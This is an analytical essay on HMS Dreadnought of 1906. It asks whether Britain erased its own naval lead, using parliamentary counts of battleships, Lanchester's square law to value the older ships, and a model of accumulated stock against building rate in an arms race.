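# HMS Dreadnought and when a leader's own breakthrough resets an arms race

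## Britain's naval lead and the ship it launched in 1906

HMS *Dreadnought* was a Royal Navy battleship that entered service in December 1906. It carried ten 12-inch guns, while most battleships of the day carried four, and it was about three knots faster. All the major navies, including Germany's, soon began building ships on the same pattern. Battleships with a main battery of heavy guns of one calibre became known as dreadnoughts, and earlier battleships, which usually had four heavy guns and many lighter ones, became known as pre-dreadnoughts. Britain had more pre-dreadnoughts than any other country, and critics have argued ever since that it gave up this lead and let its rivals start again on equal terms.

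### Battleships and how people counted them

Battleships were built to fight other battleships. They combined the heaviest guns and the thickest armour that a navy could put afloat, and lighter warships could not face them in a gun duel. Angus Ross's *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* summarises the theory of Alfred Mahan, an American naval officer whose books both the British and the Germans admired. Mahan held that a trading nation needed some control over the oceans, which it could get with a concentrated fleet of first-class battleships that could defeat an opponent's fleet. Cruisers scouted and protected merchant ships. Britain had more at stake at sea than its rivals, since by 1900 about 58% of the calories its people ate came from overseas.

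British governments turned this into a rule, the two-power standard, under which the navy should at least equal the next two strongest navies combined. Kelley Ross (2004), in *Dreadnought*, dates it to 1889, after war scares over Russia, when the two powers were mainly France and Russia. By 1906 Japan had destroyed much of the Russian fleet, and members of Parliament usually counted France and Germany instead. They disagreed on how strict the rule was. Some wanted a margin of 10% above equality to allow for ships on distant stations, while the Prime Minister accepted the rule only as a rough guide.

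To apply the rule one had to count battleships, and the count depended heavily on who was counting. The usual official source was the Dilke Return, a table that Parliament published each year at the request of the politician Sir Charles Dilke. According to Hansard (1906), the official record of parliamentary debates, it covered seven navies and gave each ship's launch date, displacement and armament, for ships "built and building". It made little allowance for quality. One member complained that five ships on the first-class list were ones the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, had itself described as poorly protected and three-quarters worn out. The reply in Hansard (1906) was that ships stayed in their old class as long as they kept their guns. In a single debate that July, which Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1906-7* reports at length, speakers offered four different pictures of the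 same fleets:

| What the speaker counted | Britain | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| First-class battleships in the Dilke Return, built and building | 61 | 58 (next two powers) |
| First-class battleships in *Brassey's Naval Annual*, a private yearbook, as Arthur Lee read it | 49 | 51 (next two powers) |
| First-class battleships in the same yearbook, built and building, as Carlyon Bellairs read it | 51 | 41 (France and Germany) |
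| Battleships under fifteen years old at the start of 1906, by Captain Hervey's count | 47 | 29 (France and Germany) |

Lee and Bellairs used the same yearbook, so Lee's "next two strongest" presumably included a navy other than France's or Germany's. Britain met the standard on most of these counts and fell just short on Lee's.

Britain's lead over Germany alone was much larger. History of War's *British Battleship Classes of the First World War* puts the British fleet of 1905 at fifty modern first-class battleships. The best official figure for Germany covers ships completed, and comes from a minister's answer in Hansard's *Battleships British and German*, which gives 14 German battleships finished from 1899 to 1905, against 27 British. Germany also had older vessels, and a wider count makes its fleet look bigger. The Colonist's 1909 newspaper article *British and German Ship-Building*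 took figures of 34 German battleships and 59 British from the Dilke Return for March 1908. When work on the *Dreadnought* began, Britain seems to have had roughly twice as many recent battleships as Germany, and rather more than twice as many modern battleships altogether.

Britain's lead was narrower in the newest battleships. In March 1905 the Admiralty told Parliament that from 1900 to 1904 Britain had laid down 13 battleships, Germany 10, and France and Russia 6 each (Hansard, 1905). (Laying down a ship means starting to assemble its keel, or backbone, in the yard.) So Britain's lead over Germany in battleships begun was only about 1.3 to 1 before anyone had laid down a dreadnought. Part of Britain's advantage came from older ships, and a new type of battleship could threaten that part most.

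### Fisher, Tirpitz and the Navy Laws

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who took charge of the Imperial Naval Office in 1897, devised the German building programme. He wanted a fleet so strong that the Royal Navy could destroy it only by taking losses that would leave Britain exposed to France and Russia. He did not expect to beat the Royal Navy outright, but he reckoned that such a fleet would force Britain to treat Germany as an equal. He thought a smaller fleet concentrated in the North Sea might be enough, because the British had to spread their ships around the world.

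His instrument was the Navy Law, a statute that fixed the size of the fleet years ahead. According to Sandhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, the law of 1898 provided for nineteen battleships and the law of 1900 for thirty-eight. Later amendments added other ships and sped up the replacement of old ones. In Hansard (1910), a British minister gave the amended target as 38 battleships under twenty years old by 1920. The age limit meant that Germany would keep ordering replacements even after the fleet reached its full number. By the Admiralty's figures, Germany had sanctioned twenty more battleships for the years 1905 to 1917 by the end of 1904, so it was going to build many of whatever type was current in those years.

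The central figure in Britain was Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became First Sea Lord, the professional head of the navy, in October 1904. He took the post promising to cut spending without losing strength, and he scrapped many old ships. Angus Ross argues that Fisher cared less about battleships than about what the navy later named the battlecruiser, a ship with a dreadnought's heavy guns, higher speed and thinner armour. The 1905–06 building programme partly supports this view, since it contained four armoured cruisers (the Admiralty later dropped one) and only one battleship, the *Dreadnought*.

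### The design

A typical battleship of 1900 had four 12-inch guns in two turrets, lighter guns along its sides, and piston steam engines that drove it at 15 to 18 knots. Fisher's design committee, which met in early 1905, kept the 12-inch gun but dropped the lighter guns, except for small ones to fight off torpedo boats. It put ten of the big guns in five twin turrets, placed so that eight could fire to either side, twice as many as on an ordinary battleship.

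The committee also chose steam turbines, which no battleship had used before. In a turbine, steam spins a bladed shaft directly instead of pushing pistons up and down. Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, calls this in many ways the more important change. The turbines raised the speed to 21 knots and saved about 1,000 tons. They also let the ship hold a high speed for long periods, whereas piston engines at full power soon risked a breakdown. Only the armour did not improve much. It was slightly lighter than in the *Lord Nelson* class, the last British pre-dreadnoughts.

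The ship displaced about 18,000 tons and was 527 feet long. Published figures for its cost range from £1,672,483 to £1,785,683, and the minister who presented the 1906 naval budget rounded it to £1.8 million. He compared it with the *Collingwood*, a large warship from about twenty years earlier, which had cost about £700,000.

### Why one calibre helped at long range

By the early 1900s, better gunnery was extending the expected battle range to about 6,000 yards. A 12-inch shell left the *Dreadnought*'s guns at 2,725 feet per second and took more than six and a half seconds to travel that far. Nobody could measure the range well enough to rely on hitting with the first shots, so gunners fired and then corrected their aim. An observer high on the mast watched for the columns of water that the shells threw up, and told the gunners to shoot further if the splashes rose in front of the target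 or less far if they rose behind it.

Correcting aim by watching shell splashes works only if the observer knows which guns made which splash. A 6-inch gun and a 12-inch gun need different elevations to reach the same distance, so an error in one is little help in correcting the other. If a pre-dreadnought fires both together, the 12-inch shell might land 100 yards beyond the target and the 6-inch shell 300 yards short. An observer who mistakes the short splash for the heavy shell's will order the heavy guns to add 300 yards, and the next 12-inch shell will land 400 yards too far. The light guns also fired faster, so their more numerous splashes hid those of the heavy guns. A captain could order the light guns to stop, but then he was carrying guns he could not use. On a ship with a single calibre, the crew could use every splash to correct the aim of all the guns.

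Other arguments supported the same conclusion. The small gun's main advantage was its rate of fire, which counted for little once crews had to wait for each shell to land before correcting their aim. Naval Gazing adds that 6-inch shells fell at a steeper angle at long range, which left less room for error. A shell falling at an angle *θ* that just clears the near side of a target of height *h* reaches the water about *h*/tan *θ* further on, so the range can be wrong by roughly that distance and the shell will still hit. With illustrative angles of 5 and 10 degrees, a target 30 feet high allows about 114 and 57 yards of error respectively. The range of torpedoes was also growing, which gave captains good reason to stay at a distance where only heavy guns did much damage.

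It is less certain how much the confusion of splashes mattered in practice. According to a passage reproduced on the blog Military Analysis (2010), most historians cite the point, but some still dispute it. The other arguments for heavy guns, based on rate of fire, angle of fall and torpedoes, would hold even if observers could tell the splashes apart.

### A year and a day

Portsmouth dockyard laid Dreadnought's keel on 2 October 1905 and launched the hull on 10 February 1906. The ship began sea trials on 3 October, a year and a day after the keel was laid, and joined the fleet that December. Battleships generally took several years to build, and Fisher wanted the speed to show other countries that Britain could outbuild them in any new race.

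The figure slightly overstates the yard's speed. Workers had been stockpiling material and making parts since May 1905, and had put in about 6,000 man-weeks before the official start, equivalent to some 270 men working for those five months. The designers had simplified the internal structure and used a small range of standard plates. The yard then raised its workforce on the ship from 1,100 men to about 3,000 and required a 69-hour week instead of the usual 48. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, also attributes the speed to guns and turrets already completed for other ships. That seems doubtful, since the Admiralty ordered the *Dreadnought*'s own guns and turrets in July 1905; more likely it gave them priority over those for the *Lord Nelson* class. Even with the head start, the ship was built very quickly, though a yard could not keep up that pace for ship after ship.

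### The claim that Britain had cancelled its own lead

Arthur Lee, who had been a junior minister at the Admiralty under the Conservatives, raised the objection in the House of Commons before the ship had gone to sea. On 27 July 1906 the new Liberal government proposed to start three dreadnoughts that year instead of the four its Conservative predecessors had planned. Lee replied that the *Dreadnought* had "discredited" every existing type of first-class battleship, and that only a count of the new type now meant anything. He expected Britain to have seven such ships laid down in the near future, France six, and Germany and the United States three each, which would leave Britain well short of the two-power standard. These numbers were forecasts from announced programmes, and Lee did not say whether his seven included the three battlecruisers Britain had ordered.

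Arthur Balfour, who had been Prime Minister when the Admiralty ordered the ship, made the argument more carefully. He said that if the design performed as its designers expected, four such ships together would be almost invulnerable to any existing fleet. Britain would then have to build the new type as fast as any two other powers combined, and foreign programmes suggested that it was already falling behind. Hansard reports him as saying that "the inventive genius shown in designing those ships" now endangered the two-power standard.

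The Prime Minister, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, went further than Balfour. He was ready to believe that, without the ship, Britain would perhaps now be "better off in relative strength". He presented this as Balfour's own view, though in the printed report Balfour speaks of a danger and an avoidable expense and never quite says that the ship was a mistake. The point suited both men, since Balfour wanted more dreadnoughts and Campbell-Bannerman wanted to slow the competition. Their agreement is good evidence that the idea was current in 1906 but weak evidence that it was right, because nobody yet knew how many dreadnoughts Germany would build or how quickly.

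Bellairs, a former naval officer, showed in the same debate how much the comparison between navies depended on the value given to older ships. Counting each battleship as one, he expected Britain to have 54 in four years' time and France and Germany together to have 51. But he also believed that a dreadnought was worth three ships of the *Majestic* class, British pre-dreadnoughts of the 1890s. Counted that way, the same forecast turned Britain's lead into a deficit, with 61 units against 71 for the other two.

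Two years later, the complaint came from a member of the Cabinet. David Lloyd George, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told a peace meeting in London that Britain had held an overwhelming preponderance at sea and had called for dreadnoughts when nobody else was building them. The last claim was not quite true, as Japan and the United States already had their own designs. A newspaper report of the speech, *Britain and Germany*, is held in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive. Modern writers make the same argument in stronger terms. Sandhaus writes that the ship "eliminated the existing British advantage", and the BBC's *How the Dreadnought sparked the 20th Century's first arms race* says it reset every navy "almost to zero".

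A reset, in this sense, is a change of technology that removes most of the value of what competitors have accumulated, so that their relative strength depends on what they build next. To say that Britain brought one on itself, and lost by it, is to answer several questions at once:

- How much fighting value did the pre-dreadnoughts lose, and how soon?
- How much of Britain's lead lay in finished ships, and how much in its capacity to build new ones?
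- Did Germany in fact come closer to Britain in the years after 1906?
- Would other navies have built such ships anyway, and could Britain have gained by letting them go first?
- When does it pay a leader to make its own assets obsolete?
- Which of its advantages can a leader carry over into the new generation?

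## In what sense the older battleships became obsolete

People who called the pre-dreadnoughts obsolete could mean that the ships were useless, that one would probably lose a duel with a dreadnought but might still add something to a fleet, or that nobody should order more of them because the same money bought more strength in the new type. The charge that Britain threw away its lead depends on something close to the claim that the old ships were useless, because a ship that would lose a duel can still be worth having, and a decision to stop ordering a design doesn't weaken the ships already afloat.

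Opinions have differed on how obsolete the older ships became. The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship* describes them as "virtually useless for frontline service". Mahan, in an essay that the U.S. Naval Institute published in 1906, thought their obsolescence was "more in idea, in crude impression, than in fact". In a speech summarised in The Spectator (1909), the speaker held that the new ships had shortened the lives of the older ones without yet making them obsolete, and that British supremacy would one day depend on dreadnoughts alone. Fisher's own case was largely about what to build next. According to the naval history blog Navy General Board, a policy summary he assembled in January 1907 treated cost-effectiveness as the *Dreadnought*'s main advantage.

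### What an old ship was still worth

Residual value, written *d*, is the fraction of a new-type ship that an old-type ship is still worth. A useless ship has a *d* of 0, and an outclassed one has a *d* between 0 and 1. A navy should switch to ordering the new type once *d* falls below the cost of an old ship divided by the cost of a new one. If the old type costs 90% as much as the new and has a *d* of 0.8, a navy should stop ordering it, but forty such ships already in the fleet are still worth thirty-two new ones.

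Bellairs's belief that one dreadnought was worth three *Majestics* implies a *d* of about 0.33. One can also estimate *d* from a ship's guns and armour, using a rule that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out for modern weapons and called the n-square law in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). MacKay, Price and Wood (2016), in *Weight of Shell Must Tell*, show that people in the United States, Russia and France reached much the same result independently, and two American naval officers had done so by 1905.

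Take a fleet of *x* old ships, each with firepower *f* and staying power *s*, meaning the punishment it takes to put the ship out of action. Its opponent has *y* new ships with firepower *F* and staying power *S*. If every ship can fire at some enemy throughout the battle, then in each minute:

- the old fleet loses *Fy*/*s* ships;
- the new fleet loses *fx*/*S* ships.

The fleets are evenly matched if both lose the same fraction of their ships each minute, which happens when *FSy*² = *fsx*². So the strength of a fleet is the quality of its ships (firepower times staying power) times the square of their number. One old ship is worth *y*/*x* new ones, so *d* = *y*/*x* = √(*fs*/*FS*).

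The square root arises because when fewer, stronger units replace many weaker ones, each draws more fire. Lanchester imagined a machine gun that did the work of sixteen rifles. Under his law, replacing a thousand riflemen takes 250 machine-gunners, not the 63 or so that dividing by sixteen would suggest. With a quarter as many men to aim at, the enemy hits each of them four times as often, so each lasts a quarter as long and does the work of only four riflemen.

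The *Dreadnought* could fire eight 850-pound shells to one side, a total of 6,800 pounds. A ship with four such guns could fire 3,400 pounds. If the two ships had equal staying power, the older one had a *d* of √0.5, or about 0.71, and ten dreadnoughts would match fourteen pre-dreadnoughts. If the *Dreadnought* also had twice the staying power, *d* was 0.5 and ten dreadnoughts would match twenty pre-dreadnoughts.

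The *Dreadnought* seems unlikely to have had twice the staying power of the older ships, at least of the *Lord Nelsons*, which had slightly heavier armour. According to Naval Gazing, it was more watertight because the designers removed most of the doors below the waterline. It also displaced about 18,000 tons against 16,000. These differences might justify a *d* a little below 0.71. For *d* to be as low as Bellairs's one third, a dreadnought would need nine times the quality of the old ship. The *Majestics* were ten years older and no doubt weaker than a *Lord Nelson*, but a ninefold advantage is a lot to attribute to twice the guns.

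NavWeaps, a website on naval weapons, reached similar results by working through imaginary battles minute by minute. In its tables, 1% of shots hit, each hit removes a quarter of a ship's strength, and a pre-dreadnought differs from a dreadnought only in having half as many heavy guns. Four dreadnoughts destroy four pre-dreadnoughts in about an hour and have the equivalent of three ships left. But two dreadnoughts lose to three pre-dreadnoughts after about two hours. This fits a *d* of 0.71, at which three old ships are worth 2.1 new ones.

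The same website assumed that a dreadnought cost one and a half times as much as a pre-dreadnought. At that price the old type would still be the better buy, since its *d* of 0.71 is above the break-even of 0.67. The real difference in cost was probably much smaller. If cost rose roughly in line with displacement, the break-even against a *Lord Nelson* was 0.89, and a navy had good reason to stop ordering the older type even though it was still far from useless. Some disagreed at the time. Lord Brassey's *Naval Annual* for 1908 advised building more *Lord Nelsons*. A Mr Russell, quoted in Colonist's *Naval Construction* (1909), argued that two smaller ships could carry as many heavy guns as one dreadnought, and that the dreadnought's superiority over either was probably well short of two to one.

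The figure of 0.71 is rough for two reasons. First, it ignores the old ships' lighter guns. Lanchester warned that a ship may be stronger than another at one range and weaker at a different one. A *Lord Nelson* could fire five 9.2-inch guns to either side as well as its four 12-inch guns, which brought its broadside to about 5,300 pounds. At ranges where both kinds of gun could hit, its *d* against the *Dreadnought* was about 0.88.

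The law also assumes that every ship can fire, but real battleships fought in long lines. Scientific American's *The Battleship and Gun of the Future* argued that the rear ships of a longer line of four-gun ships would be too far away to do much. At 400-yard spacing, twenty ships form a line 7,600 yards long, and ten form a line of 3,600 yards. If the lines are parallel, with their leading ships level and 7,000 yards apart, the last of the twenty is more than 8,000 yards from its nearest enemy. Old ships in large numbers were therefore worth somewhat less than the law implies.

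### Whether a dreadnought could stay out of reach

Under the formula, an old ship would also become useless if a dreadnought could stay at a distance where its own shells hit and the old ship's did not. Then *f* and *d* would both be zero, however thick the old ship's armour. Pre-dreadnoughts had 12-inch guns too, so the difference would have to lie mainly in accuracy. The naval architect Brown writes in *The Russo-Japanese War* that fire at over 12,000 yards required a considerable number of 12-inch guns, because crews had to fire salvoes to find the range.

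Even a short period of firing from beyond the enemy's range would matter. In a NavWeaps example with two identical fleets of four dreadnoughts, one fleet fired unanswered for ten minutes. It went on to destroy the other and had the equivalent of two and a half ships left. To get such an advantage over pre-dreadnoughts, a dreadnought needed enough speed to choose the range and gunnery accurate enough to hit at that range.

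Dreadnought was about three knots faster than the older battleships, or 100 yards a minute. To open the range from 7,000 yards to 10,000, a dreadnought would have to steam directly away for half an hour, with only six of its ten guns able to fire astern. It could avoid this if it had time to start the fight at long range, but it would still have to keep the enemy from closing. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1907), a 15-knot fleet whose ships all turned at once could bring its guns to bear as quickly as an 18-knot fleet. Two fleets within range would then settle on roughly parallel courses, whatever their speeds.

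The Royal Navy had its own version of this argument. Brown describes war games in which Captain H. J. May concluded in 1902 that speed was worth little in a fleet action, because the slower fleet could turn inside the faster one. His successor, Captain Slade, replied in 1906 that this worked only in open water and only for a fleet that didn't have to reach a destination. The Russians were trying to reach Vladivostok in May 1905 when the Japanese destroyed most of their fleet at Tsushima. Slade added that a faster fleet could force a battle or refuse one. The historian Julian Corbett sided with Fisher. John Jellicoe, who later commanded Britain's main fleet, thought designers should add speed until its cost became excessive. Turbines raised that limit, since they gave the *Dreadnought* extra speed without a comparable sacrifice of guns.

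Mahan's more basic objection was that a fleet that keeps together moves at the speed of its slowest ship, so a single dreadnought among 18-knot ships can go no faster than 18 knots. He also thought Tsushima showed how much a commander could do by position alone. He reckoned that the Japanese admiral, Togo, had placed his fleet so well that the Russians would have needed 14 knots to Togo's 10 just to reach the crossing point of their courses when he did, a greater margin than any designer could offer. The limit set by the slowest ship also matters for *d*, because a navy could use the *Dreadnought*'s speed advantage in a fleet battle only after it had built enough dreadnoughts to form their own squadron.

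Gunnery was the greater obstacle in 1906. Brown thinks that observers would have found it very difficult to judge the fall of shells beyond about 7,000 yards, even in ideal conditions. Rangefinders were little help. When the Russian fleet tested its new rangefinders off Madagascar on the way to Tsushima, they gave distances from 7,300 to 11,000 metres for the same target. William Sims, the US Navy's gunnery expert, found that the Japanese had scored hits only while the range was changing slowly. A dreadnought that used its speed to open the range would therefore have made its own fire less accurate.

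So a dreadnought of 1906 could not count on sinking old battleships from a safe distance, and *d* was far from zero. But *d* changed over time. The Japanese and Russians had already exchanged hits at well over 12,000 yards in August 1904, and at Jutland in 1916 the leading ships opened fire at about 15,000. As gunnery improved, the old ships' lighter guns mattered less and the number of heavy guns mattered more. A pre-dreadnought could therefore lose value without any change in the ships on either side.

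### Whether the lighter guns mattered

Mahan wanted to keep the medium guns as well. He counted 17 heavy guns and 110 lighter ones on the broadsides of the Japanese fleet at Tsushima. The Russians had more than twice as many heavy guns and just over half as many lighter ones, and they lost. Mahan concluded that volume of fire had mattered most, because it blinded the Russian gunners and wrecked funnels and unarmoured parts of the hull. If he was right, dreadnoughts were built without the medium guns that helped win battles.

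The captured Russian battleship *Orel* offers some evidence on this. Brown estimates that she was hit by about five 12-inch shells, two 10-inch, nine 8-inch, thirty-nine 6-inch and twenty-one smaller. The few largest shells made up a large share of the total weight that hit her, but the small ones threw splinters over the decks, which kept the crew from putting out fires and plugging leaks. Brown doubts that the battle can settle the question. The Japanese shells burst on the slightest contact, and probably none pierced armour six inches or thicker. The two sides' crews were also very unequal, so the number of guns explains little about why Togo won.

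The American officer Bradley Fiske calculated in 1905 that a ship armed with 6-inch guns could fire eight times the weight of shell of one armed with 12-inch guns, as MacKay and colleagues report. All of it would be wasted if the shells could not break the enemy's turrets or waterline. A reply to Mahan, published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1906), blamed his conclusions on a strong prejudice against big ships. The value of the lighter guns depended largely on distance. The older ships kept most of their value in a close fight, so Mahan, who believed that fleets that tried to fight from afar usually ended up fighting close, had reason to rate them more highly than admirals who expected ranges to grow.

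By 1908 the dispute had shifted to how battleships should be counted. Sir William White, who had led British warship design until 1902, attacked what he called the cult of the monster warship. The Spectator's *The Magazines* (1908) quoted his warning against putting the navy's eggs into "ten or a dozen baskets". The Dominion's *The Rival Navies* (1909) reported that Admirals Beresford and Custance were also sceptical. In the newspaper's reading, they objected to comparing navies by dreadnoughts alone, not to the ship itself. In June 1909 the *Fortnightly Review* published an article titled "Do Dreadnoughts Only Count?"

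The government maintained that the older battleships had not become obsolete. A letter in The Spectator (1908) noted that Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, and his deputy both insisted on counting the earlier fleet. By the following April, The Spectator (1909) described the dreadnought's great advantage in battle as "now generally admitted", but still expected Britain to rely on older ships for its margin in the Mediterranean. Most people arguing about the navy in these years, then, thought the old ships were outclassed but still worth counting, though they disagreed about how much to count them for and for how long.

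### Old battleships in the First World War

The First World War began eight years after the *Dreadnought* entered service. By then the older battleships had aged and their rivals had improved, so their wartime performance tends to understate their worth in 1906.

Britain used many of its older battleships where it did not want to risk its best ships. On 18 March 1915 sixteen British and French pre-dreadnoughts tried to force the Dardanelles, the strait that leads towards Constantinople, together with the new battleship *Queen Elizabeth* and the battlecruiser *Inflexible*. Mines sank three of the old ships, the British *Irresistible* and *Ocean* and the French *Bouvet*. In May torpedoes sank three more British ones, *Goliath*, *Triumph* and *Majestic*. These losses are weak evidence about *d*, because no enemy battleship caused any of them. A mine had also sunk the *Audacious*, one of Britain's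 newest battleships, in October 1914. The campaign does show that old battleships could be useful because they were expendable.

Jutland, the one large battle between dreadnought fleets, is better evidence. Admiral Reinhard Scheer took six pre-dreadnoughts to sea on 31 May 1916 with his sixteen dreadnoughts and five battlecruisers. The British brought twenty-eight dreadnoughts, nine battlecruisers and no pre-dreadnoughts. German sailors called the pre-dreadnoughts "five-minute ships" because that was how long they expected them to last against modern opponents. The six briefly exchanged fire with British battlecruisers at dusk, took a few hits and turned away. That night a British destroyer torpedoed the *Pommern*, which blew up, killing its entire crew of more than 800. Scheer left the squadron behind when he next took the fleet out in force.

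He had a good reason, which the formula for *d* leaves out. The old ships could make only about 18 knots, and they held the whole fleet to that speed while it was trying to escape a stronger enemy. Brown draws the same lesson from the worst of the Russian ships at Tsushima, which he calls a hindrance of no value. The formula treats every old ship as adding to the fleet's strength, however slightly, but an old ship can weaken a fleet of faster ships.

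In the Black Sea, pre-dreadnoughts did well against a ship with dreadnought guns. The battlecruiser *Goeben*, which Germany had transferred to the Ottoman navy, met squadrons of Russian pre-dreadnoughts there in November 1914 and May 1915. The Russians scored hits both times, and the *Goeben* used its speed to get away. This is roughly what we would expect when several old ships meet one new one if *d* is between 0.5 and 0.9. It also supports Slade's claim that speed was most useful for deciding whether to fight. However, two short actions are limited evidence, and they involved a battlecruiser whose captain had more reason than most to avoid damage because he was far from a proper dockyard.

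Britain still used its pre-dreadnoughts in 1916. As The National Interest notes, a squadron of them, with the *Dreadnought* as its flagship, guarded the Thames to deter German raids on coastal towns.

### How soon the Dreadnought became outclassed

Mahan predicted in 1906 that the *Dreadnought* would share "the common lot of all battleships". More like it would have to be built to accompany it, and their successors would outclass them all. By 1910, according to The National Interest, even Brazil had battleships more powerful than the *Dreadnought*, which it had ordered from British yards. The *Orion*, which joined the Royal Navy in January 1912, carried ten 13.5-inch guns, all able to fire to either side. The *Queen Elizabeth* followed in 1915 with eight 15-inch guns. People called ships with these larger guns super-dreadnoughts.

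The calculation that gave the pre-dreadnoughts a *d* of 0.71 also applies to each step. The table below uses only broadside weight and assumes equal staying power, so it probably overstates the older ship's strength in each pair.

| Older ship | Newer ship | Broadsides (pounds) | *d* of the older ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-dreadnought, 12-inch guns only | *Dreadnought* (1906) | 3,400 and 6,800 | 0.71 |
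| *Lord Nelson*, 12-inch and 9.2-inch guns | *Dreadnought* (1906) | 5,300 and 6,800 | 0.88 |
| *Dreadnought* | *Orion* (1912) | 6,800 and 12,500 | 0.74 |
| *Dreadnought* | *Queen Elizabeth* (1915) | 6,800 and 15,360 | 0.67 |

By this measure, the *Orion* outclassed the *Dreadnought* about as much as the *Dreadnought* had outclassed a typical pre-dreadnought, and it took five years. The National Interest makes a similar comparison for the *Queen Elizabeth*, but adds that the later progress came in smaller steps. The Spectator's *The Battleship of the Future* (1910) blamed a policy of "going one better and bigger" with each new design.

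This makes it hard to treat 1906 as a single reset, at least in firepower. MacKay and colleagues write that the *Dreadnought* made Britain's earlier advantage in numbers null and void, but under their square law, doubling the heavy guns would not have done that. It would also have required a *d* close to zero, and so long-range gunnery that navies lacked in 1906. The record is closer to fast depreciation, in which all battleships, including dreadnoughts, lost roughly a quarter to a third of their relative value about every five years.

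The break was sharper in how people counted battleships than in the ships' firepower. In a tally of dreadnoughts, the *Dreadnought* and the *Queen Elizabeth* each counted as one and the *Lord Nelson* as zero. Yet the *Lord Nelson*, which entered service only in 1908, had more than three quarters of the *Dreadnought*'s broadside, while the *Dreadnought* had less than half of the *Queen Elizabeth*'s.

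## Accumulated stock and rate of building: the arithmetic of a reset

If the old battleships had lost all their value in 1906, Britain would have lost its lead in accumulated stock, the ships it already had. But it would have kept the dockyards, gun factories and tax revenue that helped make it the stronger naval power, and with them any lead in building rate, the number of new-type ships a navy adds each year. How much a leader loses in a reset depends on how far its lead in stock exceeds its lead in building rate.

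### From old fleets to building rates

Suppose the leader starts with *A* old ships and the rival with *B*, and they add *a* and *b* new ships a year. If an old ship is worth *d* of a new one, then after *t* years the ratio of the leader's strength to the rival's is

(*dA* + *at*) / (*dB* + *bt*).

Old ships count in full when *d* is 1. They drop out when *d* is 0, and *t* then cancels, leaving *a*/*b*, the ratio of the building rates.

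The table below uses invented numbers. The leader starts with 45 old ships and builds 4 new ones a year for five years, while the rival starts with 15 and builds 3 a year. Strengths are measured in new-type ships. The last column gives the time lead, which is how long the rival would need to reach the leader's present strength at 3 ships a year.

| Case | Leader | Rival | Ratio | Margin | Time lead (years) |
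|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 1 | 65 | 30 | 2.17 | 35 | 11.7 |
| *d* = 0.71 | 52 | 25.7 | 2.03 | 26.3 | 8.8 |
| *d* = 0.5 | 42.5 | 22.5 | 1.89 | 20 | 6.7 |
| *d* = 0 | 20 | 15 | 1.33 | 5 | 1.7 |
| *d* = 0, leader starts a year earlier | 24 | 15 | 1.60 | 9 | 3.0 |

Without the head start, the ratio is a weighted average of the stock ratio (3) and the building ratio (1.33). The weight on the stock ratio is the share of the rival's strength that its old ships still supply. When *d* is 1, they supply 15 of its 30 units, so the result is halfway between 3 and 1.33. When *d* is 0.5, they supply a third of its strength.

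So a reset lowers the leader's ratio only if its proportional lead in building is smaller than its proportional lead in stock. If the old fleets were 45 and 30 and the building rates 4 and 2 a year, the ratio after five years would be 1.63 at a *d* of 1 and 2 at a *d* of 0, so the reset would improve this leader's relative position.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *d* shows that the ratio depends on time only through *t*/*d*. Halving the value of the old ships therefore has the same effect on the ratio as doubling the years of building, so a partial reset speeds up a decline that was already under way. In the original example, five years at a *d* of 0.5 give a ratio of 1.89, and so do ten years in which the old ships lose no value.

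A leader's stock ratio and building ratio can differ because a fleet is the sum of many years' building. If two navies had always built at their present rates and scrapped their ships at the same age, the two ratios would be equal and a reset would not change the balance. A gap between the ratios usually means the rival has recently sped up or the leader has slowed down. Germany had sped up before 1906, and if the building rates of 1900 to 1904 had continued, Britain's stock ratio would have fallen from about 2 towards 1.3 as older ships retired, with or without the *Dreadnought*.

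### Ratio, margin and time lead

A head start helps the leader most when *d* is low. In the last row of the table, the leader has built new ships for six years and the rival for five, and the four ships from the extra year raise the ratio from 1.33 to 1.6. The leader keeps this four-ship gain, but it raises the ratio less as both fleets grow.

Whether the leader or the rival seems to be gaining can therefore depend on how the lead is measured. With the same head start and a *d* of 0, the leader has 8 new ships to the rival's 3 at the end of the rival's first year, and 24 to 15 at the end of its fifth. The ratio has fallen from 2.67 to 1.6, so the rival seems to be catching up. But the margin has grown from 5 ships to 9 and the time lead from 1.7 years to 3, so the leader seems to be pulling away. The time lead also depends on what the rival does next. If the rival doubled its rate to 6 ships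 a year, its time to reach 24 ships would drop from 3 years to 1.5 before it had finished any extra ships.

A reset can also move the ratio and the margin in opposite directions. The margin is *d*(*A* − *B*) + (*a* − *b*)*t*, so it shrinks as *d* falls whenever the leader had more old ships. For the leader with 45 old ships against 30, the ratio would rise from 1.63 to 2 and the margin would fall from 25 ships to 10.

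Winston Churchill, who became the minister responsible for the navy in 1911, thought the margin in ships mattered more in war than the percentage lead. In March 1912 he told the Commons that people compared navies by percentages in peacetime, but that the right method in war was "by subtraction" (Hansard, *Navy Estimates 1912-13*). He expected two good fleets to destroy each other roughly ship for ship, leaving the larger navy with its surplus ships.

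Lanchester's square law gives the larger fleet a better result than simple subtraction does. If 24 ships fight 15 equal ones to the finish, about 19 survive (the square root of 24² − 15²), rather than 9. Under this law, the share of the winning fleet that survives depends only on the ratio between the two fleets. The numerical margin matters more when a navy has other duties. If the leader must keep 8 ships elsewhere, a fleet of 24 can still send 16 against the rival's 15, but a fleet of 20 can send only 12. Britain had many such duties, so a smaller margin could hurt it even when the ratio looked comfortable.

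Churchill also argued that old ships would regain their importance during a war, as the new ones on both sides sank. He said that if every dreadnought in the world sank that night, Britain's superiority would be greater than before. This could happen under the formula, because removing the new ships leaves only the stock ratio. In the invented example with a *d* of 0.5, the ratio would go from 1.89 back to 3, although the margin would fall from 20 units to 15.

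The real stock ratio was less impressive. According to Hansard (1913), Britain in 1912 had 31 pre-dreadnoughts launched within the previous fifteen years and Germany had 19, a ratio of 1.63. This was barely above the 1.6 the Admiralty was aiming for in dreadnoughts (a standard that seems to have covered battlecruisers too). Churchill's claim therefore depended on Britain's even older ships, or on the quality of the newer pre-dreadnoughts. He did say that the eight ships of the *King Edward VII* class, and at least eight armoured cruisers, had no equal among foreign ships of their age.

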